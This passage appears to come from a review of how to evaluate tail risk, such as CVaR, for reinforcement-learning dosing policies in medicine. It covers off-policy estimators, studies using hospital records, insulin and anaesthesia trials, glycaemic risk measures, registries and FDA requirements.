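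The method was tested on standard classification datasets, which were turned into decision problems with known answers. On one dataset, where the model was fairly accurate, the doubly robust estimator needed about a tenth as much data as the weights alone to reach the same error. On another, where the model was poor at first, the estimator did worse than the weights alone in small samples and better in larger ones. The model alone gave a fairly accurate distribution overall but relatively large errors in the risk measures, because it was wrong in the parts of the distribution that those measures depend on. An evaluator who checks only the overall fit of a patient model could miss the same problem.

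The 2022 paper extends the method to sequences of decisions. It works backwards one step at a time, as a distributional critic does, but also weights each decision. Without discounting, the equation is

$$F_{s_h}(t)=\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w_h\,F_{s_{h+1}}(t-c_h)\mid s_h\big],$$

where $s_h$ is the situation at step $h$, $c_h$ is the cost there and $w_h$ is the weight of that one decision. The estimator uses the model's prediction as a baseline at every step, so a mismatch late in treatment no longer makes the whole record useless.

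Huang and colleagues tested doubly robust estimators on a cliff-walking task and a simulator of diabetes treatment, both with 200 decisions per episode. In both tasks, these estimators had lower errors than the weights alone for the mean, for CVaR at α = 0.25 and for the distribution as a whole. With very few records, the model alone sometimes had even lower errors. The test conditions were favourable in that the researchers generated the data by mixing the new policy with random actions, so they knew the probability of every action and nothing confounded the results.

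They also improved estimates for rare high costs by estimating the probability of exceeding a threshold directly, instead of estimating the probability of staying below it and subtracting that from 1. The direct estimate uses only the weights of the few records above the threshold, while the subtraction adds the random error in the weights of all the others. On the cliff task, the direct estimate was far more accurate for both the mean and CVaR.

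Better estimators have a limit, though. Huang and colleagues prove that, once there are enough records, no method can have a worst-case expected error for CVaR smaller than a constant times

$$\frac{D}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}{n}},$$

where $w$ is now the product of the weights over the whole treatment. A good model can do much better in a particular case, but only because it supplies information that the weighted records do not.

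In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) independently developed a similar approach for sequences of decisions. Their method uses importance weights to estimate the distribution of returns and to bound its mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR with high confidence. They also discuss conditions that change over time, which matters for hospital records that span a decade of changing practice.

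More recent work tries to represent the distribution better. *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings* (2025) uses a doubly robust estimate from which a program can generate sample outcomes under the new policy. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026) estimates a separate distribution for each type of patient and picks the treatment with the better CVaR, which may not be the one with the better mean. In tests with known distributions, the median loss from choosing the wrong treatment was close to zero and about a tenth of the loss for one competing method. Choosing treatments this way protects against bad outcomes within each group of similar patients, but it may not give the best result for the tenth of the whole population with the worst outcomes, who may nearly all belong to one group.

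### Fitted Q-evaluation and records in fixed intervals

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights by training a critic on the records. For each recorded step, with reward $r$ and next situation $s'$, the program repeatedly moves its estimate towards

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The dose $a$ is the one the patient received, but $\pi(s')$ is the dose the new policy would give next. Averaging the critic's predictions over patients' starting situations estimates the policy's mean return, but gives no information about the tail. A developer could instead use a distributional critic, but its predicted tail would need to be checked against outcomes too.

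Frost and colleagues tested how well this method works when patient records have been resampled into regular intervals. Of the 50 studies they reviewed, 43 used records resampled this way, often into four-hour intervals. Resampled data are easier to use with standard algorithms, but real measurements and decisions happen at irregular times.

They first looked at 12,238 patients on continuous insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database. Staff took a median of 14 minutes to raise the insulin rate in response to high glucose, and 8 minutes to reduce or stop insulin in response to low glucose. Even a one-hour interval will often contain both the reading and the response. In the method that Frost and colleagues examined, the program pairs each interval's treatment with the average glucose from the interval before. A spike that prompted a dose change in the same interval therefore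 appears to be a result of the change. This happened to more than 70% of the reading-response pairs.

Averaging also hid many episodes of low and high glucose. If four readings in an interval are 45, 120, 135 and 140 mg/dL, their average is a healthy 110. Averaging removes the severe low from the data, so neither the mean nor CVaR calculated from the averages can account for it.

Frost and colleagues then measured the consequences by running each trained policy in the UVA/Padova simulator. A fairly good policy, standing in for a clinician, treated 18 virtual patients and made decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers trained new policies on the resulting records, either with the original timing or after resampling. They used three algorithms, one of which only imitated the recorded doses, and repeated the training 50 times for each combination. They tested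 the new policies on six other virtual patients, in episodes of up to 48 hours.

With the original timing, the two algorithms designed to improve on the recorded decisions did clearly better than the simulated clinician, and fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns fairly accurately. After the records were resampled into four-hour intervals, every algorithm did worse than the clinician, and returns were up to 60% lower than with the original timing. With two-hour or four-hour intervals, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, according to the paper's summary. The results section instead describes these figures as predicted improvements over the clinician, for policies that at best matched the clinician in the simulator.

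Frost and colleagues suggest that the policies learned to exploit patterns created by the resampling. The critic learned from the same altered records, so it rated those policies highly. More records of the same kind would not expose the error.

This experiment shows that the estimate of the mean can be badly biased, and the hospital data show that resampling can remove tail events. Neither result measures the error in an estimate of CVaR. The scores are averages over episodes, and Frost and colleagues then averaged only the middle half of the 50 training runs, which leaves out the worst quarter.

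The reward is also a poor measure of severe lows. The designers multiplied positive rewards by ten, so an hour near 110 mg/dL offsets more than two and a half hours at 40. Episodes ended early, with a large penalty, when glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL. Frost and colleagues report these early endings separately. For the two algorithms designed to improve on the records, policies trained on data resampled to every ten minutes tended to have the lowest rates of early endings, but policies trained with the original timing had higher average returns. This limited comparison suggests that the policy with the best mean return was not the one with the fewest early endings.

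The size of the effect may differ in hospitals. The simulated decisions came at random times unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas a doctor acts sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues also say that their simulator may be unusually sensitive to lost information because the policy observes only a few variables.

### What hospital studies report about harm

Studies of learned treatment policies often report deaths and other harmful events as well as the average return. These figures are useful, but they don't necessarily show how badly the worst-off patients would do.

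Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, trained policies to dose heparin, which prevents blood clots, in patients with sepsis after surgery. They estimate that their best policy would reduce mortality from 1.83% to 0.74% and the average hospital stay from 11.1 to 9.4 days. Death is a yes-or-no outcome that occurs in fewer than 10% of these patients, so CVaR at α = 0.1 would be ten times the mortality rate and add no information. The average stay could hide a small group of patients who stay much longer.

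A more serious problem is that their definition of good treatment can include cases where the patient dies. The researchers divide treatment into four-hour windows and calculate the share in which a score for organ failure does not get worse. If the share is above a threshold, they classify the treatment as good. They chose this definition because simply comparing deaths with survivors leaves out everything that happens during treatment. But if a patient is stable for 11 windows and dies in the twelfth, the share is 92%, so the treatment would count as good with a threshold of 90%. Death carries a large penalty in the reward, but the size of the reward does not affect this share.

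In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) converted expected returns into mortality rates. They grouped patients by expected return under the doctors' policy and calculated the share who died in each group. They used this relationship to estimate the new policy's mortality rate at 12.1% in one database and 29.1% in another, both lower than the actual rates.

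Expected returns also differ because some patients are sicker than others. If the new policy raises a very sick patient's predicted return to the level of a healthier patient's, the two may still have different risks of death. The resulting mortality rate is also calculated from an average, so it cannot show whether the policy makes treatment worse for some patients.

In this study, the program started a new interval when oxygen fell too low or blood acidity went outside a set range, which made it more likely than a fixed four-hour schedule to capture a sudden deterioration. However, the researchers had to fill in missing values for two thirds of patients in the larger database, and the median share of filled-in data among those patients was 87%. The researchers mostly copied the nearest earlier value, so a brief crisis between two measurements would not appear in the data.

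Yuan and colleagues' study of propofol and ketamine reports more about harm than most. It compares a policy that imitates clinicians, a set of fixed rules, and two learned policies, one of which has hard limits on doses. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | Imitation of clinicians | Fixed rules | Learned, no hard limits | Learned, with hard limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with low blood pressure, mean | 18.4% | 21.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% |
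| Time with low blood pressure, spread (percentage points) | 7.2 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Patients who need drugs to raise blood pressure | 27.0% | 31.2% | 19.4% | 18.4% |
| Unsafe actions | 6.8% | 12.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Doses that break a hard limit | not reported | not reported | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Return estimated with importance weights | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.21 | 1.29 |

The learned policy without hard limits has the least time with low blood pressure, but it takes unsafe actions almost four times as often as the other learned policy. A reader who saw only the blood pressure results might choose the wrong policy. According to the paper's text, the policy without limits also had the higher return by importance weighting, but the paper's table shows the opposite.

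The program cuts every dose to fit the limits before recommending it, so the 0.0% in the table is guaranteed and doesn't measure what happened to patients. The policy still took unsafe actions 2.1% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that it achieved its gains "without safety violations". The rate also doesn't show how those actions were distributed among patients. If the policy makes a decision every five minutes, an operation lasting two and a half hours has 30 decisions. Unsafe actions scattered at random would then affect nearly half of patients at least once, but the same rate could also come from 2.1% of patients receiving only unsafe doses.

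The study does not report CVaR or the worst patient's result, but CVaR can be roughly bounded if the spread in the table is the standard deviation across patients. At α = 0.1, it can be anything from about the mean to the mean plus three standard deviations, and the earlier 90/10 policy reaches that upper limit. The worst tenth of patients could average anywhere from about 14 to 32% of the time with low blood pressure under the learned policy with hard limits, and from 18 to 40% under the imitation of clinicians. These ranges overlap, so the table does not establish that the worst-off patients would do better under the learned policy.

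All the blood pressure results come from a learned model of how patients respond, not from patients who received the recommended doses. Yuan and colleagues call this their most important limitation. Their forecasts of an inflammation marker were less accurate for patients aged 85 or over and for those with burns on at least 40% of the body. These patients are also especially vulnerable, so predictions may be least reliable for the people who matter most to a tail estimate. The researchers also left out patients with severely unstable circulation at the start, which removes some of the most likely bad outcomes from the analysis.

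Yuan and colleagues estimated the return in four ways, including importance weights, a doubly robust method and fitted Q-evaluation. All four estimates were 24 to 29% higher for the policy with hard limits than for the policy that imitated clinicians. They take this agreement as evidence that the improvement is real, and it makes an error specific to one method less likely. But all four methods use the same records, so if doctors gave ketamine to patients who were already more stable, all four could be wrong in the same direction.

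### Who would be harmed by the change

Even a perfect estimate of the outcome distribution does not show which patients a new policy would harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a severe low under the old policy, and 10% would have one under the new policy. The two distributions are identical, and so is any risk measure calculated from them. The same patients may have a severe low under both policies, so that the change affects nobody. Or the new policy may protect all of those patients and harm a different 10%.

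Patient records cannot show what would have happened to the same person under a different policy, because each patient received only one treatment at a given time. A larger database or randomisation can improve the estimate of how common lows are under each policy, but neither solves this problem.

The distributions set limits on how many people the change could harm. If the new policy reduces the rate of severe lows from 10% to 6%, the share of patients who have a severe low only because of the change is between 0% and 6%. The share it protects is four percentage points higher, between 4% and 10%.

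Information about patients can narrow these limits. Suppose half the patients are under 65 and their rate falls from 12% to 2%, while the rate among older patients rises from 8% to 10%. The overall rate still falls from 10% to 6%, but now the change must harm at least 2% of older patients, or 1% of all patients. A doctor could keep the old policy for older patients, an option that the overall mean and CVaR would not have revealed.

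The same distinction applies to the size of the harm. If 10% of patients have a cost of 100 under each policy, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100 for both. Yet the average increase in cost for the tenth of patients who lose most from switching policies could be either 0 or 100. An unchanged CVaR is therefore not evidence that switching leaves nobody worse off.

In a simulator, the evaluator can run both policies on each virtual patient with the same meals and sensor errors, and see exactly which patients do worse under one policy than the other. A real patient with a long-term condition such as diabetes can try one policy for several weeks and then the other. This gives an estimate of the average difference for that person, although the weeks may differ in other ways. Real patients can't be compared under both policies this way when the outcome is death.

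## Trials in people and devices in use

In a prospective trial, patients receive the doses a policy recommends, so researchers can measure the policy's effects instead of estimating them. Few learned policies have reached this stage. Frost and colleagues found three human trials in their review, and only one tested a drug, insulin. The others tested deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. The review covers policies learned from existing health records, so it leaves out some trials of dosing algorithms.

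### Insulin advice on hospital wards

People with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin but respond to it poorly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, developed their policy from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. A learned model predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose, and the policy learns by trial and error on that model while imitating doctors' doses.

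Doctors then used the policy's advice to treat sixteen inpatients for five days, reviewing every recommendation and adopting 90.2% of them. The primary endpoint was the change in mean daily finger-prick glucose, which fell from 200 mg/dL on the first day to 155 on the last. The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the fall came from the policy rather than from regular hospital meals and closer attention.

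Nobody had a severe low in blood glucose, and the average time below 70 mg/dL on the last day was 1.3%. For 16 people, that adds up to five hours. The average would be the same whether each person spent 19 minutes below 70 mg/dL or one person spent all five hours there.

In a stronger test, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 adults with type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses from a machine-learning system or from senior endocrinologists, again for five days. The primary endpoint, time in range, averaged 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% interval for the difference was −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. The result met the trial's standard for *non-inferiority*, which allowed the system to be at most 6 points worse. No severe lows occurred in either group.

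The published figures allow a rough estimate for the worst-off patients. Median time below 54 mg/dL was 0% in both groups, and three quarters of patients were at or below 0.4% with the system and 0.6% with the doctors. Subtracting the average times in the other glucose ranges from 100% gives an average time below 54 of about 0.6% with the system and 0.9% with the doctors. The quarter of patients with the most time below 54 must therefore have averaged at least about 2% with the system and 3% with the doctors, above the usual limit of 1%. Both averages would still be above the limit after allowing for rounding.

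Some of the worst results came from the doctors' group. Among patients in that group who took only long-acting insulin, time in range averaged 65% with a standard deviation of 40 points, so at least one patient must have been in range less than 40% of the time. Patients on the same treatment in the system's group averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 18 points.

Doctors also checked the system's doses before patients received them, and rejected eight of 760. If those eight were the dangerous ones, the trial shows that the system is safe with a doctor checking its doses, but not whether it would be safe without one. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease and those having surgery, who are more likely to have bad outcomes. DecenTrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* listed a further trial as recruiting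 in August 2025, with a planned enrolment of 140 patients on general wards.

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) uses "human validation" in its summary to mean comparing the model's recommended doses with clinicians' doses. This was not a trial, because the evaluation used past records and no patient received the model's doses. The model learns a whole distribution of returns, but the summary reports only its mean estimated reward.

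### Longer trials at home

Trials outside hospital last longer, but most of their algorithms adjust a treatment plan from time to time instead of controlling each dose. *A Bayesian decision support system* (2025) tested an adaptive algorithm's weekly advice on long-acting and mealtime insulin in 84 adults with type 1 diabetes. Over 12 weeks, A1C, the primary endpoint, fell by 0.4 percentage points more with the adaptive algorithm than with a dose calculator that did not adapt. Neither group reported severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis.

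Nimri and colleagues ran a six-month trial in 2020 with 108 people aged 10 to 21 who used insulin pumps. According to the review *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, the algorithm's adjustments were non-inferior to doctors' for keeping glucose in range and limiting lows, and the algorithm's group had fewer severe adverse events. *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024) found that an algorithm supporting doctors with mealtime doses in type 2 diabetes was non-inferior to the best care from doctors alone.

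In one small trial, a neural network controlled an insulin pump. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pryor and colleagues tested the network on six adults with type 1 diabetes, who each spent one week with it and one with their usual automated system. The network reproduced the doses of a conventional controller rather than discovering its own dosing strategy. It used about a three-hundredth of the memory, so that it might fit inside a pump. Patients' glucose was below 70 mg/dL for an average of 1.6% of the time.

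In a retrospective check, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original controller's. That threshold is the VaR of the difference at α = 0.01, and it doesn't limit how large the other 1% of differences can be. If the network gives a dose every five minutes, about three doses a day differ by more than 0.032 units. The doses did not differ when glucose was already below 70 mg/dL, which is reassuring, but a large dose at 150 mg/dL can cause low glucose two hours later.

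Policies that learn to control a pump by trial and error seem to be at an earlier stage. The review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes one such controller, designed for meals that the patient doesn't announce, which its developers evaluated on virtual patients.

### Anaesthesia in fifteen volunteers

The most detailed results for individual participants come from an older study of propofol, an anaesthetic that doctors infuse into a vein. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) trained a policy to keep the *bispectral index* (BIS) at a target. The index is calculated from brain activity. It is about 95 in a conscious person and falls as anaesthesia deepens. Every five seconds the policy chose one of 15 infusion rates. Like an insulin pump, it could stop giving the drug but could not remove any from the body.

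The policy learned from 50 million simulated episodes. Moore and colleagues then tested it on 1,000 simulated patients who differed in their response to the drug. Three quarters of these patients were within 5 points of the target at least 80.6% of the time, just above the study's goal of 80%.

The researchers then tested the policy on fifteen healthy volunteers. It held each volunteer at targets of 40 and 60 for about half an hour per target, and the researchers applied a painful electrical stimulus to the thigh partway through. There was no control group, and the goals came from earlier studies of other controllers. The paper lists every volunteer's result, so readers can calculate the tail. The table shows the share of time spent within 5 points of the target.

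| | Target 60 | Target 40 | Both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 84% | 64% | 74% |
| Median volunteer | 89% | 67% | 76% |
| CVaR across volunteers, α = 0.1 | 64% | 33% | 60% |
| Worst volunteer | 60% | 28% | 60% |
| Volunteers who met the 80% goal | 10 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The paper's summary gives higher medians, of 92.8%, 79.0% and 85.5%, which do not match its individual results. The typical volunteer met the goal overall according to the summary, but most volunteers missed it according to the individual results. The simulation had predicted that most would meet it.

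The worst result, 28%, came from a volunteer who had a cold and coughed heavily. Surgical patients have colds too, so this result shouldn't be dismissed as an outlier. It was less alarming than it looks, because the volunteer's median BIS was about 47, which is lighter than the target of 40 but well below the other target of 60. Time within 5 points of a target does not distinguish this deviation from waking up. A misconfigured syringe pump cut another volunteer's session short, a failure that a simulation of the body alone would not include.

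Moore and colleagues say that more rigorous clinical studies are needed. Conventional controllers have had larger trials. In *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 180 surgical patients to automatic or manual control of propofol, using a system built on standard target-controlled infusion. The trial's primary outcome combined the typical error with its variation over time. A good result for that system is evidence that automatic control can work, but not that a learned policy will work, because a learned policy may fail in other ways.

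UVA School of Medicine's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports a 16-week randomised trial of an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses based on sensor readings. Breton, one of the researchers, presents newer data-driven methods as a next step.

### How clinical measures compare with CVaR

None of these trials made CVaR its primary endpoint, but clinicians already use several measures of bad outcomes. The usual limits, 4% of time below 70 mg/dL and 1% below 54, apply to each person, but trials often average the results over participants, which hides who exceeded the limits.

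Reporting the share of participants who meet a limit solves part of this problem. If 90% of participants spend no more than 1% of the time below 54, then VaR across participants at α = 0.1 is at most 1%. Like any limit on VaR, this doesn't show whether the remaining tenth spend 2% or 20% of the time below 54.

Severe hypoglycaemia, low blood sugar that requires someone else's help, is closer to the harm patients fear. Trials usually count these events per 100 person-years, so five events in one person look the same as one event in each of five people. Also reporting the number of people affected would distinguish the two cases.

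The *Glycemia Risk Index* (GRI) combines lows and highs in one score. Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, describe it as a measure based on clinicians' preferences across glucose ranges. Its formula, which Klonoff and colleagues published in 2022, is

$$\text{GRI}=3.0\,t_{<54}+2.4\,t_{54\text{–}69}+1.6\,t_{>250}+0.8\,t_{181\text{–}250},$$

where each $t$ is the percentage of time in that range in mg/dL, and any total above 100 counts as 100. Higher scores are worse. Applied to the averages in Ying and colleagues' trial, the formula gives about 29 for the system and 31 for the doctors.

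The GRI weights severity only in steps, so an hour at 30 mg/dL counts the same as an hour at 53. It also lets improvements in one range offset harm in another. Suppose a new policy reduces time between 181 and 250 by 10 percentage points but adds 2.5 points below 54. The score improves by 0.5, although the added lows alone are two and a half times the usual limit.

| Measure | Threshold rate? | Weights severity? | Calculated per person? |
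|---|---|---|---|
| Time below 70 or below 54 mg/dL | Yes | Only through the choice of threshold | Yes, but often averaged afterwards |
| Share of participants within a limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Severe lows per 100 person-years | Yes | No, beyond the definition of severe | No |
| GRI | No, a weighted sum of four ranges | Yes, in steps | Yes |
| CVaR of time below 54 mg/dL across participants | Only for each reading | By duration, not depth | Yes, then averaged over the worst-off |

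Not everyone would choose the GRI's weights. Chandak and colleagues asked five commercial language models to compare summaries of simulated patients' glucose. Newer models' rankings agreed more closely with the GRI than older models' did, but some still weighed mild lows against mild highs differently. Using CVaR does not settle this disagreement, because someone still has to choose which outcome to average. A trial that reported the CVaR of the GRI across participants would describe the people with the worst scores but keep the GRI's trade-off between highs and lows.

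### Why trials rarely settle the tail

Severe lows are too rare for most trials to measure. A three-month trial with 100 people covers 25 person-years. At an assumed rate of 4 severe lows per 100 person-years, the expected number is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. Even if the policy doubled the rate, the chance of none would be 14%.

If a trial of this size has no severe lows, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 12 per 100 person-years, three times the assumed rate. The next table applies the same assumption to the insulin trials, counting only the people who used the algorithm and ignoring dropouts.

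| Trial | People on the algorithm | Length | Comparator | Primary endpoint | Person-years | Expected severe lows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 5 days | None | Mean glucose | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Ying and colleagues | 75 | 5 days | Senior doctors | Time in range | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Weekly advice for adults | 42 | 12 weeks | Non-adaptive calculator | A1C | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Nimri and colleagues | 54 | 6 months | Doctors | Time in range | 27 | 1.1 |
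| Pryor and colleagues | 6 | 1 week | Usual automated system | Safety and feasibility | 0.1 | Under 0.01 |

The five trials together gave about 38 person-years of experience with the algorithms, enough for one or two severe lows at the assumed rate. The true rate varies with the type of diabetes and the setting, and hospital staff may catch a low before it becomes severe. Rodrigues and colleagues' review of seven randomised trials found no increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but trials this small could easily miss a doubling of the rate, and the reviewers themselves point to the small samples and short follow-up.

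They could also show a difference by chance. At the assumed rate, each group in Nimri and colleagues' trial would be expected to have about one severe low. More than a quarter of the time, the groups would differ by two or more events even if their true rates were equal. The smaller number of severe adverse events in the algorithm's group is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm is safer.

A trial would need roughly 590 person-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4 to 8 severe lows per 100 person-years. With three months of follow-up, this is about 2,400 people per group. The trial would need even more people if a few participants had most of the events.

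Time below 54 mg/dL is easier to study because sensors record it for everyone. Ying and colleagues could average it over the worst-off tenth of the 74 people in the system's group who had sensor data, counting seven people fully and an eighth in part. The estimate would be uncertain but easy to add to the results. It would not replace a count of severe lows, since a person may sleep through an hour at 50 mg/dL one night and need an ambulance on another.

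### Registries and adverse-event reports

Once a device is on sale, far more people use it than could join a trial. At the assumed rate, a registry that follows 10,000 users for a year would record about 400 severe lows. Comparing these users with 10,000 similar people on another treatment could reveal a difference of about 15% in the rate of severe lows. A registry can also include pregnant women, people with kidney disease and others whom trials tend to exclude.

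The comparison is not randomised, though. People who get a new pump may already have better insurance, more training or more frequent lows. Adjusting for recorded differences helps but leaves hidden confounding, as in evaluations based on hospital records. Users who stop wearing the device after a bad experience may also drop out of the data, which makes the worst outcomes look better than they were.

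In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes adverse-event reports in a database called MAUDE. The FDA warns that the reports alone cannot establish how often an event happens. Fifty reports of severe low blood sugar might come from 10,000 users or 100,000, and if users report only one event in ten, the true number of events is 500. Reports about a device can also increase after a news story, even if the device has not become more dangerous.

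Averaging results across software versions can hide a harmful update. If the first version of an algorithm causes 2 severe lows per 100 person-years and an update raises this to 6, a year split evenly between them gives an average of 4. Registries and incident reports therefore need to record the software version. If a policy keeps learning on each patient's device, the version number may not identify the policy that gave the dose.

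Most experience from trials in people and devices in use comes from conventional controllers. It shows what can go wrong with sensors, pumps and people. For example, after a report that a sensor stuck at a high reading, evaluators can simulate that fault as a realistic test of a learned policy. They cannot assume the same failure rate, however, because the learned policy may respond to the fault with a different dose.

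### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's rule for interoperable automated glycemic controllers (21 CFR 862.1356) covers software that adjusts insulin through compatible sensors and pumps. The manufacturer must show that it has controlled every identified hazard and validated each control in the final device. It must also test whether treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with a sensor or pump. Clinical data must represent the intended users, and the FDA can require further data after launch to look for rare adverse events.

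In 2023, the FDA issued *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, which covers automatic control in medical devices, including those for anaesthesia. This guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that manufacturers consider disturbances, sensor faults and differences between patients, and plan a fallback mode for when automatic control is no longer safe.

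Neither document requires CVaR or sets a limit on the average outcome of the worst-off patients. Their approach is closer to a worst-case analysis, in which the manufacturer lists dangerous conditions and shows that the device handles them. This can cover a fault too rare to appear in any trial, such as a sensor that freezes during a software restart. But someone has to think of the fault first, which isn't necessary when calculating CVaR across trial participants.
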